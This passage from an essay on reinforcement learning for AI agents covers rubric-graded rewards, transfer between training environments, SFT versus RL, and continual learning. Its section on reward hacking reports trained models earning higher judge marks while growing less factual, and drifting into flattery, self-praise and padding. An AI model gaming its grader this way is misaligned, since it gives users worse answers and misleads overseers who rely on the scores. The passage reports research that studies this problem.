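One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents for a full correction, but the reference answer is to give about 150 at first, because correcting too fast is risky. The seven grading criteria include using the formula, recommending the safe dose and explaining why it is only partial. Under the weights that Gunjal and colleagues assigned, they are worth 5.3 points in total. An answer that used the formula and the patient's data correctly but then recommended all 780 at once, about five times the reference dose, would earn at least 1.7 points, or about a third of the total. A lenient judge might give it 2.7, or about half.

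In another version, which worked better overall, the judge reads all the criteria and gives a single mark from 1 to 10, so it can treat a dangerous dose as decisive. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B, after different kinds of training, scored on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by doctors.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
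| RL, with an overall mark from the judge | 23.9% |
| RL, with an overall mark and a reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL, with model-written criteria and no reference answer | 32.0% |
| RL, with doctors' criteria | 34.8% |
| RL, with model-written criteria based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Criteria and reference answers each added about eight points to the plain mark, and together they added 12. Criteria written by a model worked as well as those written by doctors if the model saw a good answer first. In the main evaluation, on the full benchmark, criteria improved on the plain mark by up to 31% in relative terms. But GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and that evaluation, so the model may partly have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. A gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is safer evidence because it depends much less on how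 a judge scores answers.

### Better marks for worse answers

Scale AI later tested this worry directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained one model with GPT-4o-mini as judge and another with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. They then had three leading models from different companies mark the answers against the same criteria.

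With the weaker judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's marks levelled off. The researchers measured how often all three panel members rejected a criterion that the training judge had newly marked as met. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weaker judge, but stayed between 15 and 21% with the stronger one. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that covered only half of a two-part criterion, but the weaker one made about seven times as many.

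A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. The panel compared the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the same model before RL. Panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, nearly a point lower for factual correctness, and almost three points lower for conciseness.

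The criteria probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. Listing all the ways an answer could mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should mention. Gunjal and colleagues had met the same difficulty, since removing the criteria about pitfalls made no difference to their model's score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that models trained this way can drift into flattery, self-praise and padding, which are harder to detect than a model gaming a program. The panel in Mahmoud's experiment also consisted of language models, and each setup had only one training run, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

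Changing the grading criteria during training may help. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter web-research agent to write long reports. For each question, a language model searched the web and drafted criteria from what it found. During training, it compared the agent's latest reports and added criteria for strengths and faults that the list had missed. For example, a new criterion could penalise the agent if it started copying passages word for word to earn credit for its citations. The method kept the criteria on which the reports' scores varied most and dropped any on which they all scored the same.

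The agent averaged 53.9 on four benchmarks after fine-tuning and 65.6 after RL, close to the 64.9 scored by OpenAI's deep research product. Search-R1, which was trained on questions with short answers, averaged 14.9, although it was an older model and didn't produce the citations that one benchmark requires. These results are good evidence that RL can improve work with no single right answer. However, all four benchmarks also use written criteria, so they could miss the kind of decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

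### Whether checking is an engineering problem

RL succeeded first on tasks whose results were easy to check, so its record so far may be weak evidence that it will work in medicine or management. Karpathy's 2026 remark that models stagnate or stay rough outside subjects like mathematics and code fits this pessimistic view.

People who expect RL to spread reply that checks can be built. The suppliers of training environments that Patel describes are one sign that laboratories will pay for them. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, write criteria with specialists' guidance and use them to train agents. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining programmed checks with written criteria worked better than using either alone.

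Having experts write criteria also takes much less of their time than having them mark every attempt. Yang and colleagues' web agent made about 54,000 attempts at 2,200 tasks. Marking the attempts would take a specialist 13,500 hours at 15 minutes each, while writing criteria would take 1,100 hours at half an hour per task. But Li and colleagues warn in their survey of environments that hand-built ones are expensive and cover only a limited range of situations. OpenAI still uses trained reviewers to grade its GDPval benchmark of professional tasks, and calls this costly but increasingly necessary.

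The engineering view is convincing about judges, because stronger ones make far fewer mistakes and random mistakes do limited harm. It is weaker on what to put in the criteria, since even a judge that applies an incomplete list perfectly will reward the wrong thing. Somebody has to keep reading the answers to find what the list left out, which gets slower and more expensive for tasks further down the table. None of these experiments offers a method for tasks whose results take months to arrive.

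The most useful evidence would come from experts who compare an agent's work before and after RL without seeing the criteria it trained on. Mahmoud and colleagues came closest. They used language models instead of experts and found that the work was worse after RL.

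## Whether trained agents generalise and keep learning

Most work is hard to check, so an agent doing it has to rely on what it learned from tasks that are easy to check. The doubts about general intelligence therefore depend partly on transfer, meaning how much training on one kind of task helps with another. In the experiment by Zhai and colleagues, training on search did not improve performance in mathematics overall, but the two have little in common. A fairer test is to train an agent in one interactive environment and evaluate it in another.

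### Trained in one environment, tested in five

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran this test in five text environments. In WebShop, the agent looks for a product that fits a description. In SearchQA, it answers questions with a search engine, and in TextCraft it crafts items as in Minecraft. In ALFWorld, it does simulated household chores, and in BabyAI it travels around a grid to find and move objects. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters in one environment at a time, using GRPO with eight attempts per task. The table shows the larger model's average scores out of 100.

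| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The larger model gained about 41 points on average in the environment it had trained in and 3.4 points in the others, where the smaller model gained 3.3. Over 60% of the larger model's transfer came from the four tests in BabyAI, where training in each of the other environments helped. Across the other 16 combinations of training and test environments, it gained about 1.7 points on average, and its score fell in five of them.

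Some of the transfers have plausible explanations. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18 points. The base model had pasted the whole request into WebShop's search box, while the trained model picked out the important details. Training on BabyAI cut the WebShop score by 18 points. Xi and colleagues think this is because BabyAI tells the agent which actions are available at each step, and the agent came to depend on that information.

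The agents often could not cope with environments with different tools and rules, but they transferred much better to harder tasks within one environment. Training only on WebShop's easy tasks raised the larger model's score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

### One environment after another

Xi and colleagues then trained the larger model in a second environment after the first, in all 20 possible orders. Its score in the first environment fell surprisingly little, by an average of two points. The largest loss was about nine points, in TextCraft after training on SearchQA.

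They also say that the model did at least as well in the second environment as a model trained only there. But in their detailed results, it beat the single-environment version in only five of the 20 orders and scored 2.3 points lower on average. Mastering one environment therefore didn't help the model score higher in the next, although we might expect it to if the model were building up a general ability.

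Some of the losses were in environments that neither training stage used. An agent trained in ALFWorld scored 72.9 in BabyAI, but its score fell to 49.7 after further training in WebShop, well below the base model's 67.0. A developer who tested the agent only in ALFWorld and WebShop would have missed this drop.

Training a model in all five environments in sequence worked about as well as training it on a random mixture of tasks from all five. The experiments covered only a few orders, and forgetting was worst in ALFWorld and SearchQA. Sequential training could let developers add new environments without starting again. But doing well in five environments after training in all of them shows only that a model can learn those skills, not that it can generalise to new environments.

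These were small models from one family. A larger model may have more general knowledge for the training to draw on.

### What makes practice carry over

A similar study at Meta, *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), had worse results in unseen environments. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four environments at a time, and its scores in the others fell as training went on. They therefore looked for the kind of training that reduced those scores the least.

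Realism wasn't the main factor in how well training carried over to new environments. Training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, prepared the model better for simulated laboratory work in SciWorld than training on ALFWorld did, although ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve handling objects in similar ways. Liu and colleagues think training carries over better when the agent has a lot of information to read and must plan long sequences of actions. Four environments are too few to establish that, but they tested the effect of more information by adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw, and this consistently improved its performance in unseen environments. Having the model reason step by step during training also helped preserve its other skills.

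A wide range of training environments seems to help more. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports a separate experiment in which a model was trained with RL only on synthesised tasks, such as trip planning. The model improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks with tools it had not trained on. Another DeepSeek model, trained with RL only on code and search, did not improve on them. In these experiments, Yao's claim that RL generalises holds for training with many invented tools, but not for training on code and search.

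It is less clear how far adding environments keeps helping. In *EnvFactory* (2026), going from 50 to 75 training environments improved performance on unseen tool-use tasks more than going from 75 to 85, but the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10. In *CUA-Gym* (2026), adding environments without adding data helped computer-use agents only modestly. That test used distillation because repeating RL for every setting would have taken too many resources.

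Results in robotics are similar. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), training on a single task made a robot model worse at handling unfamiliar objects, but training on many tasks with a suitable algorithm made it better. Adding more objects to the training helped most with new objects, and adding more scenes helped most with new scenes. If language-model agents behave the same way, training them on more programs will prepare them for new software better than adding tasks in the same program.

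### Whether imitation only memorises

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) gave RL much of its reputation for producing general skills. In one of its two tasks, a model has to combine four playing cards to make 24. The model trained with jacks, queens and kings all worth 10, and then had to play with them worth 11, 12 and 13. If the cards are 2, 3, 5 and a king, one solution under the training rule is $2\times(10+5-3)$. Under the new rule, the same expression gives 30, so the model needs a different one, such as $13+5+3\times2$. In the other task, the model learned to follow a route using compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right".

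The table shows results for the text versions under the new rules. The card scores are the percentage of games solved, and the navigation scores are the percentage of correct steps.

| Task under new rules | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Navigation | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |

The contrast in navigation is large, but RL had not replaced imitation. Chu and colleagues found that the model needed supervised fine-tuning before RL to produce answers in a stable format.

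Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that failures like these occurred because the instructions in the training examples never changed, so the model learned to ignore them. In Sokoban, they told the model to give its moves as numbers, but used a scoring program that accepted only the original words, such as "up" and "left". The model still did well because it ignored the new instruction. When they used different random words for the moves in each training example, SFT handled new instructions much better. When the examples also included written reasoning, it handled harder puzzles too, and matched or beat RL.

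Two later studies attribute poor generalisation to the length of training and the amount of data. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 worked mathematics solutions. After one pass through the solutions, the model had improved little outside mathematics and had got worse on some tests. After eight passes, its coding score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% and its score on a science test from 44.1% to 63.3%, but it had also become more likely to answer harmful requests.

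Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that RL usually trains on several attempts at each problem and SFT on only one. When they gave SFT as many attempts as RL, including wrong ones, it transferred from mathematics to other kinds of reasoning about as well as RL did. With the best mixture of examples, it transferred better than RL.

But 90% of that mixture came from a model already trained with RL, and so did the written reasoning that Lin and colleagues used. Imitation could pass on what RL had produced, as in Kim and colleagues' work on distillation. These results show that SFT can do more than memorise, but RL may still be a good way to produce examples worth imitating. They also come from mathematics and puzzles, so they are weaker evidence about agents that use real software.

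### A long list of skills and its cost

Patel thinks the laboratories have mostly built a long list of trained skills. In his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, first published in June 2026 as *The sample efficiency black hole*, he describes RL as a way of using compute to find good data. RL needs some early successes, so laboratories also pay people to demonstrate the work. He says each skill needs at least hundreds of experts to write examples and grading criteria. For example, the companies that supply this data advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files. The model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task.

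Patel estimates that people take in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions. He responds to the objection that larger models need less data by arguing that scaling up the current kind of model could reduce the amount only about tenfold.

His figure follows from the scaling formula in DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper. A model with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of training text has a prediction error of

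$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $E$ is error that no model can remove. With the published values $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, the most efficient use of compute makes the parameter term $\beta/\alpha \approx 0.82$ times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same total error. It would then need about $1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$ times less data. Patel thinks people are thousands to millions of times more efficient than today's models.

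Patel's account of what each skill requires is less well supported. Xi and colleagues' model learned TextCraft from 444 tasks and the AppWorld agent learned from 72, and neither used hundreds of experts. In the published experiments described earlier, models mostly made four to 64 attempts at a task at a time, though laboratories may use more for their products. Patel's account fits legal or office work better, because experts have to write the criteria for judging it.

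Patel also offers a reply to his own complaint. Training a person benefits one worker, but once a model has learned a skill, every copy can use it. If teaching a model to edit documents cost $10 million and people used the skill a billion times, the training would cost one cent per use, so even inefficient learning is affordable for common tasks. If only one company needed the skill and used it 10,000 times, the same training would cost $1,000 per use. The cost of training is therefore much harder to justify for a company's unusual procedures than for popular programming languages, unless skills learned elsewhere transfer or the agent can learn on the job.

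### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests, on a small scale, whether an agent can learn on the job. The agent has to explore unfamiliar games without instructions and work out their rules and goals (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). In spring 2026 the best AI score was 0.50%, according to the benchmark's paper. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

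The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. Changing the harness made a larger difference than changing the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapted harness with its reasoning effort set to none. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

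The 37-point gap between Astra's two scores can't come from extra RL, because both are from the same model. Sol scored 7.8% in the standard harness, so most of Astra's lead over Sol there must have another cause, but comparing two released models can't show how much of that lead is due to RL. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits investment in pretraining, RL and alignment together. A laboratory could also train a model on many games of the same general kind, which would make new ones more familiar.

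The scores count against the view that agents can only repeat skills they were trained on. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra worked out each game's mechanics and wrote them down as compact logical rules, which is at least a simple form of the world model that LeCun says agents need. But games respond immediately to every action, whereas learning how a company works may take weeks, and some mistakes there are expensive.

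### Learning in the context and in the weights

Astra learned each game's rules in context, and its weights didn't change. If the harness deleted the context, Astra would have to work out the rules again from the beginning.

The same is true of the agent that fixes the date bug. During one rollout, it can learn that the project treats the year 1900 specially. A harness can save this in a file for the next session, and the note is useful and easy to correct if it is wrong. But the agent has to reread its notes each session, and it can read only a limited amount. More than 20% of DeepSeek-V3.2's attempts at BrowseComp questions exceeded its context of 128,000 tokens. Summarising the work so far and starting again raised its score from 51.4% to as much as 60.2%. Discarding all the earlier tool calls raised it to 67.6%, so keeping more of what an agent has read is not always better.

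Changing an agent's weights could make an improvement last without notes. Sutton wants this to happen continually, as part of the agent's ordinary work. One test would be to have an agent work for a company for a month, delete its notes and context, and then give it new jobs there. The agent would meet Sutton's demand if it did those jobs better than a fresh copy, had needed no separate training phase, and was no worse at other work. None of the agents in this section has passed such a test.

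Cursor's autocomplete model comes closer than most systems to continual learning because Cursor updates it on users' data, but Javed objects that each user's data competes with everyone else's. If 100,000 users counted equally, each would supply 0.001% of an update. Giving each user a separate model would avoid this but lose the advantage Patel describes, that training a model once serves every copy.

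Agents are harder to update this way than autocomplete. A user normally asks for a bug fix once, which gives GRPO a group of only one attempt, and the advantage is then always zero. Liu and colleagues point out that most data from deployed models are single attempts like this. The data are also off-policy by the time the developer uses them for RL, because the model in training has changed since it produced them. An algorithm with a critic could learn from single attempts, but it would still need a signal of whether each one succeeded. A user closing the window doesn't provide that signal, because they may be satisfied or may have given up.

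Forgetting may be easier to manage than Javed fears, since Xi and colleagues' model lost only two points on average when it trained in a second environment. But each training stage used hundreds or thousands of tasks, with eight attempts per task scored by a program. This is much closer to a laboratory's next training run than to an agent learning from a single correction by a user.
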